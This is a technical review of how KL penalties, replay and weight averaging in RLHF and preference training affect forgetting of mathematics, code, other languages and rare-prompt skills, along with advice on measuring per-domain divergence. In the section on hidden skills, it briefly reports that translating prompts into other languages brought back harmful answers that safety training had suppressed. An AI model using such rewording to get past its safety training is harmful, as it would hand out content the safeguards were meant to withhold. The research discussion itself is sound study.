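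The important comparison is between runs with the same training KL and different prompts. If their performance on code drops equally, the predictor view gains strong support. If it drops more in the runs trained without code prompts, the coverage view is right that training KL means little without the prompt list. If hardly any run gets worse, the on-policy view gains support, and testing the other two views would require longer training or a weaker penalty. The researchers should also fit the relationship between training KL and performance loss on some groups of runs and use it to predict the losses in a group they left out, because a developer with a new prompt list and reward model needs that prediction.

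## Whether a stronger KL penalty prevents losses on other tasks

The closest work to that experiment is a sweep of β, in which researchers train copies of a model with different KL penalty strengths and test each copy on tasks outside the training prompts. If the penalty protects other tasks, a larger β should reduce the losses on them. Ouyang and colleagues ran such a sweep for InstructGPT in 2022 and compared it with another remedy, mixing pretraining text into RLHF training.

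### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues first saw the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, two benchmarks where a model answers questions about a passage. Some SQuADv2 questions have no answer in the passage, and many DROP questions require counting or comparing numbers. Scores on HellaSwag and French-to-English translation also fell. The scores in the table are for prompts with a few worked examples. In the table, PPO is reinforcement learning with the default β of 0.02, and PPO-ptx adds the pretraining text.

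| Benchmark | Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 175 billion | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 1.3 billion | 25.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP | 175 billion | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 175 billion | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 175 billion | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

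The largest PPO model ended about 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points below it on translation, even though it had trained on its own responses throughout, with a KL penalty. On-policy training therefore doesn't always prevent forgetting, at least when the reward comes from a learned model.

Part of the fall in scores may be due to a change of style. SQuADv2 and DROP use the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between a response and a short reference answer. For one DROP question, the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its twelve words match, so a word-by-word F1 gives it 0.4 instead of 1. RLHF may well encourage full sentences, since people tend to like them. Such a change would still be drift, but the lower scores would overstate the forgetting.

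It is also unclear how much of the loss came from reinforcement learning. The default penalty measures divergence from the SFT model, while the table reports losses relative to GPT-3. If SFT had already damaged a skill, a penalty that held the policy close to the SFT model would preserve the damage. On SQuADv2, the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3 and slightly below the PPO model.

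The SFT column, however, is for a baseline trained on the demonstrations for sixteen epochs. Reinforcement learning started from a different model, which trained on them for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. That starting model probably performed much better. When Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO-ptx at 1.3 billion parameters for twice the usual length, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and then fell slightly below. This suggests that reinforcement learning caused most of the loss on these two benchmarks, and that pretraining text slowed the loss without stopping it.

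### The two sweeps

Ouyang and colleagues tested values of β up to 2.0, a hundred times the default, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining text. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. They report similar results when GPT-3, the baseline for measuring losses, replaced the SFT model as the reference for the penalty, so the choice of reference does not explain why the penalty failed.

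A β of 2.0 is a strict penalty on the training prompts. In the earlier example with responses A and B, a reward gap of 0.027 was enough at the default β to move the optimal policy from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1. At 2.0 the same shift requires a gap of 2.7, which means that labellers prefer A in about 94% of comparisons. The optimal policy would therefore change its responses substantially only where people had a clear preference.

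The result fits the coverage view, which predicts that a stronger penalty on customers' prompts will not prevent losses on other tasks. But Ouyang and colleagues plotted scores against β, not against the KL divergence each run reached. A run with GPT-3 as the reference starts from the SFT model, which already differs from GPT-3, and training may end before the policy has moved back close to GPT-3. The sweep therefore shows that a large β did not prevent forgetting, but not that forgetting occurred at a small KL. It also covers only the smallest model and two English reading benchmarks.

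The second sweep varied γ, the weight on pretraining text. At 1.3 billion parameters, a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on both benchmarks. The reward on held-out prompts fell too, but only a little at the values that reversed the losses. Ouyang and colleagues chose 27.8 because it worked well at every model size. Labellers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value.

In few-shot tests, PPO-ptx recovered nearly all of the loss on SQuADv2 and scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag. On translation, the largest model regained about 10 of the 13 points lost. PPO-ptx recovered less without worked examples in the prompt. The largest model scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3 and 13.1 for plain PPO.

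This contrast is the best evidence from real RLHF that the choice of text matters more than the strength of the constraint. However, the two remedies use different losses as well as different inputs. A KL penalty on passages of pretraining text would have separated the effect of the inputs from that of the loss.

### The price of a large β

A large enough β can prevent losses on other tasks by stopping the policy from learning anything, at least at the optimum. As β grows, the best policy under the objective approaches the reference on every training prompt. If training starts at the reference, the best move is to stay there, and an unchanged model keeps its performance on other tasks. But a developer needs to know how much reward the policy gives up at each value of β.

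In the two-parameter example from the discussion of guarantees, the best step is $F^{-1}g/\beta$, so β changes the length of the step but not its direction. The reward gained is proportional to $1/\beta$, and the divergence on the other task is proportional to $1/\beta^2$.

| Remedy | Reward gained | Other-task KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.011 | 5 |
| β = 10 | 0.0011 | 0.05 |
| β = 1, with no step in the flat direction | 0.010 | 0.0005 |

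Raising β tenfold gives up 90% of the reward, whereas blocking the flat direction gives up 9% and leaves a hundredth of the drift. Moving along the flat direction barely changes the responses to the training prompts, so the KL penalty can shorten the harmful part of the step only by shortening the whole step.

For small steps, the change in accuracy on the other task is also roughly proportional to the length of the step. A developer who raises β to halve the loss of accuracy therefore gives up about half the gain in reward. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the run. If most of the available gain comes from over-optimising a flawed reward model, users may not notice the loss of half of it.

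A large β does not stop all learning when the reference differs from the starting model, as in the InstructGPT sweep. There, a large β trains the SFT model to write like GPT-3 again on customers' prompts, and the effect of this on its SQuADv2 answers is as uncertain as the effect of any other training. Ouyang and colleagues also used Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient. Under Adam, multiplying the penalty by a hundred pushes the responses to training prompts back towards the reference but does not freeze the weights.

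Labellers' ratings fall if β is raised too far. In a separate sweep that kept the pretraining text, Ouyang and colleagues found that ratings were poor at both β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 and 0.02. The penalty was therefore useful for its original purpose, keeping the policy away from text that the reward model overrates. But β = 2, which is a hundred times the default and still had not restored the benchmark scores, also made the model worse at the job RLHF was meant to teach it.

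### Averaging the weights instead

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared the penalty with a remedy that uses no prompts. They averaged the weights of the models before and after RLHF,

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model before RLHF, $\theta$ is the model after it, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Because the averaging happens after training, a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without training again.

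They used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and then trained it on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured losses relative to the fine-tuned model, which was also the reference for the KL penalty, so their comparison avoids the mismatch in InstructGPT. The benchmarks covered common sense (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French.

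Most of their runs used rejection sampling. The model generated 32 responses to each prompt and was then trained on the one the reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common sense scores improved at first and then declined.

They tested the KL penalty with PPO at β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The larger penalties only partly reduced forgetting, and averaging gave a much better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores. With rejection sampling, they tried other remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes in the weights, and penalising the squared difference between the old and new models' outputs. All of them reduced forgetting but lowered the reward, and averaging did better than nearly all of them.

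Lin and colleagues plotted these comparisons as curves but give numbers for a refined version of averaging that uses a different $\alpha$ for each part of the network. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a published 7-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed set of preference comparisons between responses.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 |
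| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 |

These gains are small, but every measure improved, including the one for how well the model answers users. The table doesn't include a run with a stronger KL penalty, so it shows how much averaging helps but not how much better it is than the penalty.

The range of β was also narrow. In more than twenty runs, PPO with β below 0.05 collapsed before it reached its best reward. Typically, the model suddenly refused to answer or broke off mid-sentence. The comparison therefore has no successful run without a penalty, so it cannot show how much forgetting a β of 0.05 had already prevented. A collapsed model loses its other skills too, so the penalty did protect them in this limited sense.

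Averaging does better, which is surprising because in the small-step approximation it has the same effect as a larger β. Averaging multiplies the change in the weights by $\alpha$, and dividing β by $\alpha$ does the same to the best step, $F^{-1}g/\beta$. If RLHF runs stayed within that approximation and trained to the optimum, the two curves would coincide. The difference that Lin and colleagues found means that real runs do not meet these conditions, perhaps because they take large steps, stop before the optimum or become unstable.

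One of their experiments supports the first explanation. They averaged only the first 8 of the 26 layers and left the other layers as RLHF had trained them, which improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Under the small-step approximation, shrinking part of the best step always lowers the reward, so the trained model must have moved too far in those early layers, even when judged only by reward. Lin and colleagues argue that the improvement occurs because different tasks share features in the early layers. A proof about a much simpler classifier supports this argument.

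They also tried replaying pretraining text, using up to four times as much of it as RLHF data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that a small sample may underrepresent some abilities, and even the largest replay set held little more than 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. This result limits what the success of PPO-ptx shows, because Ouyang and colleagues chose γ based on SQuADv2 and DROP, which both test reading comprehension, and translation performance recovered less.

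### Training without the penalty

If the KL penalty prevents forgetting, removing it should increase forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* tested this by running GRPO with the KL coefficient β set to 0.05 and to 0. With rewards of 0 or 1 and five responses per prompt, both settings gave about the same gain on the new task and about the same loss on other tasks, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval, where the trade-off changed with the penalty.

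That exception may matter for RLHF. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, which makes it closer to InstructGPT's training than multiple-choice questions or arithmetic puzzles are. In the team's results for its larger models, reinforcement learning also caused the most forgetting when IFEval was the new task. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, in points. The GRPO runs used the penalty.

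| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

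REINFORCE learned less than GRPO in every row, and a model that learns little has less opportunity to forget. On Countdown, for example, Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO. The GRPO result is more impressive because the gain came with no measurable loss.

These experiments show that on-policy training can avoid forgetting without a penalty. They cannot show whether a stronger penalty would prevent forgetting where on-policy training causes it, which is the question InstructGPT raised, because most of the runs had no forgetting to prevent. The same limit applies to the GRPO runs by Shenfeld and colleagues, which also used no penalty and showed little forgetting.

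*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning* gives a slightly more favourable picture of the penalty.

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on sequences of image tasks with and without the KL penalty, using GRPO and RaPO, a new variant designed to retain earlier tasks. Performance was higher with the penalty in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 1.6 points. These gains are about the size of the reported spread between runs, so the effect is small if it exists. The paper concludes that the penalty is not the main reason the models resist forgetting.

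Other researchers have found larger effects. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) trained a model on part of a planning task with SFT, then on new examples with a policy-gradient method at several values of β. Without a penalty, the model overfitted the new examples and steadily forgot what it had learned during SFT. A strong penalty kept it from learning the new examples, and a β of 0.0001 gave the best balance. On-policy training alone therefore did not protect the old knowledge, but a light penalty helped. However, the old and new examples came from the same planning task, so a penalty should also help under the coverage view.

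The penalty can also reduce forgetting in supervised training, where forgetting is usually much worse. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* reports this reduction for LoRA fine-tuning.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that a KL coefficient of 0.001 reduced forgetting substantially. Adding replay of text that stands in for the model's earlier training data brought the reduction to more than sevenfold without impairing learning of the new task. With the same replay and a coefficient of 0.01, forgetting almost disappeared, but the model learned the new task slightly less well. Combining the KL penalty with replay worked better than using either alone, which matches the InstructGPT result that a modest KL coefficient works best alongside old data.

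## Which tasks drift: code, mathematics, other languages and rare prompts

Replaying old data protects the skills in that data, so a developer using replay needs to know which skills are at risk. The obvious candidates are mathematics, code, languages other than English, and prompts that are rare in any collection. Researchers have measured mathematics far more thoroughly than the others.

Most of these studies give benchmark scores but no KL value for the training prompts, so a falling score shows forgetting but not that it happened at a small KL. Shenfeld and colleagues and the Cornell team recorded KL and tested code or mathematics, but they trained on narrow tasks or documents, not on human preferences.

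### Mathematics after training on chat

Preference data for a general assistant consists mainly of conversation. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes UltraFeedback, a common open collection, as general conversational data with no special focus on mathematics.

Much of the evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a reward model and trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, write the loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ as

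$$-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ is the margin. The formula follows from the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, so β keeps its meaning, but training never computes the KL divergence. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +5 and −5 give the same loss as −20 and −30, although in the second case the policy has moved away from both responses.

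In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared DPO with the SimPO method, which drops the reference policy from the loss. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7% before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 1.5 points under either method. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the sampling error in the difference between two scores near 50% is about 4 points, far smaller than the GSM8K losses.

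The size of the drop depended on the data as well as the method. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to rank the responses for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the drop after DPO shrank from 18.9 points to 14.2, and the drop after KTO, another preference method, shrank from 11.7 to 2.3. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to SimPO reduced its drop on the newly ranked data from 13.0 points to 4.6.

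Two later papers report the same pattern. In *FocalPO* (2025), a Mistral model scored lower on both GSM8K and MMLU after preference training, and in *RePO* (2025), GSM8K scores fell below those of the SFT model. By 2025, preference training appeared to regularly lower mathematics scores.

Qu and colleagues then used much the same training procedure and found the opposite. Both groups started from the base Llama-3-8B model, fine-tuned it on the UltraChat conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback. The table shows the GSM8K scores.

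| Training | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| DPO | 38.7 | 55.0 |
| SimPO | 31.5 | 52.5 |
| KTO | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 54.4 |
| CPO | 46.9 | 48.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| R-DPO | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| ORPO | 50.0 | 44.4 |

Of the eight preference methods, only R-DPO lowered the score in both studies. The other seven raised it in one and lowered it in the other, though some of the changes are within sampling error. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a rise from 47.5 to 51.5 for Llama-3-8B under SimPO, consistent with the newer result.

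Training settings may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Qu and colleagues ran the released SimPO models through their own tests and got highly similar results. If that means the released Llama model scored close to their own 52.5, the same weights scored about 20 points higher in one test than in the other. Meng and colleagues had already suspected that part of the drop came from testing the models with the wrong chat template, the markup that shows where a user's message begins and ends.

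Still, not every loss is an artefact. In the newer tests, Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score fell 14.7 points with ORPO but rose 2 or 3 points with DPO and SimPO, so the choice of training method can matter a great deal under the same protocol.

Qu and colleagues do not report a KL value with these scores, but the margin can be calculated from their training records. With DPO on Llama-3-8B and β at 0.01, $\sigma(-\beta m)$ settled at 0.343, so $\beta m$ was 0.65 and the margin was about 65 nats. The policy had clearly moved on the training pairs, and its GSM8K score rose by almost 6 points.

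However, the margin is not a KL divergence. A policy could reach 65 nats mostly by making the rejected responses much less likely, and these would add almost nothing to the reverse KL because the policy would hardly ever produce them.

Zhu and colleagues tested three descendants of DeepSeek-R1, all reasoning models that write out long working before they answer. They sampled five responses from each model to every UltraFeedback prompt, used a reward model to rank the responses by their final answers alone, and trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. BVPO, their variant of DPO, adds pairs that the model wrote with its reasoning switched off.

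| Model | Before | SimPO | DPO | BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 44.7 | 45.9 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 60.5 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 74.7 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

Several of these gains are too small to mean much, but no average fell by more than 0.1 point. The on-policy explanation would be that the responses came from the model itself, although the team sampled them only once, before training. The team did not report KL with these scores either.

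When mathematics does suffer, one possible cause is that preferences and mathematics use the same parts of the network. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trained a small adapter that adjusts individual features inside Gemma-2 models, where a feature is a direction in the model's internal activations. In one comparison, the adapter achieved a lower preference loss and a higher TruthfulQA score than full fine-tuning, but mathematical reasoning collapsed. The paper suggests, without testing it directly, that the features needed for the preferences may have been closely tied to those needed for mathematics. An adapter that can act only through such features may also be more prone to this problem than ordinary training.

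### Reasoning after safety training

Safety training can leave out mathematics entirely, since its prompts are mostly harmful requests and its target responses are refusals. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 such examples for five epochs. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning.

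The table shows results for s1.1-32B, which other researchers built by giving Qwen-32B-Instruct reasoning training. AIME is a competition mathematics exam, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The last column is the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
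| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then did worse on all three reasoning tests than it had before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning scores much less. Its effect on AIME is uncertain because the exam has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems.

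Losing accuracy did not always make the model safer. On a third model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points while the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it lowered GPQA by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues note that SafeChain came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and conjecture that data close to a model's own distribution does less damage. The predictor view implies the same, since training on such data should produce a smaller divergence. They did not measure KL, so their results don't test this explanation.

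These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on text that other models or people had written, with no KL penalty or on-policy training, so they are weak evidence about what an RLHF run on safety prompts would do. They do show that fine-tuning on a thousand examples with no mathematics in them can badly damage a model's performance on mathematics.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews ways to avoid this damage, including building the safety data from an existing reasoning model's filtered responses and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data can give a better trade-off, which seems to conflict with the DirectRefusal result. Perhaps the damage comes from repeating the same short argument many times rather than from short reasoning itself. *SAVeR²*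 (2026) uses a brief supervised warm-up followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on moderately difficult prompts, and claims that this improves safety without reducing general capability.

### Code

Code can be missing from preference training when developers collect prompts from ordinary users of a chat service. InstructGPT's ten prompt categories, for example, include none for code. There is far less evidence about the effect on coding skill than about the effect on mathematics.

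*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) applied preference methods to models that had already been fine-tuned and tested them on programming problems. Performance fell in 47.4% of cases, stayed flat in 36.8% and improved in 15.8%. These percentages match 9, 7 and 3 cases out of 19, so the sample is small.

Some of the damage came before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered Llama-3-8B's scores by 5.1% on basic code generation and 7.0% on algorithmic problems. Preference training fully reversed such losses only a quarter of the time.

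But the preference training in this study was aimed at code, so the study does not measure drift from chat data. If anything, it complicates the coverage view. Including code in the training prompts applies the KL penalty to code, but it also lets the preference data change the model's coding skill, and bad preference data can make that skill worse.

The best evidence on drift from other kinds of training comes from the experiments described earlier. Code scores fell after ordinary fine-tuning on news passages, but GRPO on narrow tasks barely changed scores on the old benchmarks, one of which tests Python.

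Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise code, answer questions about it and follow instructions in other languages, although code and non-English instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do some of this but needed more careful prompting. Their evidence was a handful of examples, not a benchmark. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to an instruction in another language. Both instruction following and the tendency to answer in English had spread beyond the kinds of prompts that were common in training.

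Drift can also be checked on other tasks after training on mathematics. Lambert says that he and his colleagues on Tülu 3, an open post-training project, found that models trained with checkable rewards were very good at changing selectively, for example by learning mathematics "without OOD degradation", which means without harm on prompts unlike the training ones. He said this in answer to a question and gave no scores or KL values. His remark agrees with the GRPO results above, but it is weak evidence about RLHF because a checkable reward on mathematics puts narrower pressure on a model than a learned reward on general chat.

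### Other languages

Developers often want an English assistant and filter their data to match. *CroCo* (2026), which extends preference training to seven European languages, describes it as still "comparatively underexplored" outside English.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine published 7-billion-parameter models from before, during and after alignment. Because they did not train the models themselves, they could not vary one part of the training at a time. They tested how well the models answered multiple-choice questions about a passage and extracted from a passage the exact words that answer a question, in nine languages (Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu).

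On multiple choice, the aligned models improved in most languages and never did significantly worse than the pretrained ones. On extraction, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu 2 and 0.8% for Starling.

The fine-tuning data partly explains this. About 13% of Tülu 2's supervised data was in languages other than English, although its developers had meant to use English. Zephyr's supervised data, from UltraChat, was 99.9% English. Ryan and colleagues counted 13 examples in Russian, 4 in Korean and none in Bengali among its roughly 1.46 million. Tülu 2's data contained 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million.

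These counts describe the supervised stage. The pretrained Mistral model had already lost skill in most languages by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before Zephyr's preference training began. As with InstructGPT's SFT model, a KL penalty measured from the supervised model could only have prevented further damage, even if it had covered all nine languages. The study reports no KL values.

The same split appears in English dialects. Ryan and colleagues asked the models to name the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers. The pretrained models were right about 5% to 8% of the time for every group.

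| Model after supervised fine-tuning | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (later Zephyr) | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat (later Starling) | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Scores rose for every dialect, but most for American English, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference training had a much smaller effect. It gave Zephyr a further significant gain on American English, but the changes for Starling were not significant.

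A benchmark average over English speakers would correctly show all of this as improvement. Supervised fine-tuning on mostly American-style English also helped Nigerian speakers, by 20 points or more, though less than it helped American speakers. Penalising all change on Nigerian English to protect it would have prevented most of that gain.

Preference training can also be used deliberately to improve a model's responses in other languages. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), models improved over successive rounds of preference training in several languages, and their benchmark scores did not fall below those of the starting model. The results suggest preferences can also transfer to languages without direct preference training in them. But this may not hold for every multilingual task, since French-to-English translation got worse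 in both InstructGPT and the model that Lin and colleagues trained. Answering a question in French and translating French accurately may draw on different skills.

### Rare prompts

Little direct evidence exists about drift on rare prompts, such as unusual formats or specialised requests that appear once in many thousands. The Bengali results are the closest, but Bengali is rare only in this training data, and hundreds of millions of people speak it.

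Drift on rare kinds of prompts is hard to detect, partly because such prompts seldom have thousands of good test questions. With only 100 questions, two equally skilled models can score up to about 14 points apart through sampling error alone. Testing the model on the same questions before and after training, and comparing the results question by question, reduces this error, but a loss of 5 points would still usually go unnoticed.

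Ryan and colleagues tested a kind of prompt that preference training probably left out. They collected 554 questions from an internet forum that asked for opinions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and used the reward model that trained Starling to score 181 countries as answers to each question. The reward model's overall ranking closely followed American opinion, with a rank correlation of 0.93 against a 2017 Gallup poll across the countries that appear in both.

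They then ranked the same countries by the probability each language model gave the answers. Starling's ranking was close to the pretrained Mistral model's and had little in common with the reward model's, so reinforcement learning had not passed on the reward model's strong preferences about countries. They conclude that a model keeps its base model's preferences on such questions if they don't come up in preference training.

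The lookup-table example predicts this kind of outcome. However, the measure is coarse, because a ranking can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change considerably. The measure also would not detect a general shift in tone or length.

Ryan and colleagues compared each model's distribution over answer choices with the distribution of human answers on 245 survey questions asked in seven countries. Agreement with Americans exceeded agreement with Jordanians by 0.3 percentage points for pretrained Llama 2 and by 4.5 points for Llama 2 Chat. Agreement with Nigerians went from 2.5 points above agreement with Americans in the pretrained model to 3.5 points below it in the chat model. Agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly.

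These questions were also unlikely training prompts, but here the distribution did move. The two findings are compatible because the Llama comparison includes supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, and the survey measure picks up smaller changes than a ranking does. Still, they show that measured drift on unseen prompts can depend a lot on which prompts a researcher tests.

### Lost skills and hidden skills

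A lower score on a task may mean that a model can no longer do it, or that the model no longer does it when asked in the usual way. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that the second case is common. On their account, a model implicitly infers what kind of task a prompt poses, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the kinds of task in the fine-tuning data, so the usual prompt no longer elicits a skill the model still has.

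"Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference" describes experiments with prompts changed to look less like the fine-tuning data while requiring the same skill. Since fine-tuning data is mostly in English, translating a prompt into another language often made it different enough. Translation recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had reduced, and brought back harmful answers that safety training had suppressed in ChatGPT.

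A small calculation shows how large a hidden loss can be. Suppose a model either works through a mathematics problem, and is right 90% of the time, or replies at once, and is right 20% of the time. The reference policy works through 95% of its attempts, so its accuracy is 86.5%. Training on brief chat answers lowers that share to 30% and changes nothing else. Accuracy falls to 41%, and the reverse KL on the prompt is

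$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.95}+0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.05}\approx 1.5\ \text{nats}.$$

All of that divergence comes from how the models begin their answers. An instruction to work step by step would bring both models back to 90%, and the KL on the reworded prompt would be close to zero. If training had instead damaged the model's ability to carry out the steps, the KL on the original prompt could be just as large, but rewording would not help. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the KL on a failing prompt which kind of loss has occurred, and has to try other wordings.

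Hidden losses, where a model keeps a skill but fails to show it, could explain several of the results above. The DirectRefusal examples pair every request with the same short reasoning, and a model that reasoned as briefly on AIME problems would fail many that it could still solve at length. The 2024 study measured GSM8K scores using prompts with five worked problems, unlike a normal chat message, and the suspected template mismatch would hide a skill without removing it. In Bengali, the models answered multiple-choice questions as well as before but extracted answers less well, so they probably still understood the language. None of these studies tried rewording the prompts, so hidden loss is only a plausible explanation for each result.

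Translating the prompts worked because fine-tuning changed the model less on prompts further from the fine-tuning data, in this case prompts in other languages. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the coverage view, which predicts the most drift on prompts furthest from those the penalty covers. It fits better with *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, which found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. GSM8K problems in English may be in that range, close enough to chat for the new habits to carry over but too rare in the training data for their drift to add much to the penalty.

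A user who asks an ordinary question gets a worse answer whether the skill is hidden or lost. The distinction matters more to the developer, who may be able to restore a hidden skill with a different system prompt or a few examples. The developer also cannot assume that safety training has removed a behaviour it has suppressed.

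## Measuring and penalising divergence on the prompts to be protected

Several of these cases remain unresolved because few researchers measured the KL divergence on the prompts where scores fell. A developer who still has the reference policy can measure it on those prompts, and can also penalise it there by adding anchor prompts, which are used in training only for the KL penalty.

### Measuring drift one domain at a time

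The developer needs a separate set of prompts for each domain, such as Python problems, competition mathematics and questions in each language users write in. These prompts should look like real requests, in the usual chat format, and must stay out of training. Both models then generate several responses to each prompt at temperature 1, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. Sampling at a lower temperature would favour likely responses and measure something other than the KL divergence.

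Sampling responses from the trained policy gives the reverse KL, and sampling them from the reference policy gives the forward KL. In both cases the developer runs each response through both models, computes the exact KL between their next-token distributions at each position, and adds up the results. Averaged over many responses, this sum equals the KL between whole responses. It is less noisy than the log-ratio of the sampled tokens, and it can't be negative. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the full next-token distribution for the same reason when KL is part of the training loss.

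Reporting the KL per response as well as per token is useful because researchers compute per-token averages in different ways. Sabbaghi and colleagues average within each response and then across responses, so a short response counts as much as a long one. Suppose a 10-token response and a 1,000-token response each contribute 1 nat. Their method gives about 0.05 nats per token, but dividing the total divergence by the total token count gives about 0.002.

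A mean can also hide a few large changes. If 980 of 1,000 prompts have a KL of 0.02 nats and the other 20 have 4 nats, the mean is about 0.1 nats, the same as if every prompt had a KL of 0.1, but the 99th percentile is 4 nats. Developers should therefore report an upper percentile beside the mean and read the responses to the prompts with the highest values. With a few hundred prompts, the 95th percentile is more reliable than the 99th, which would depend on only a handful of them.

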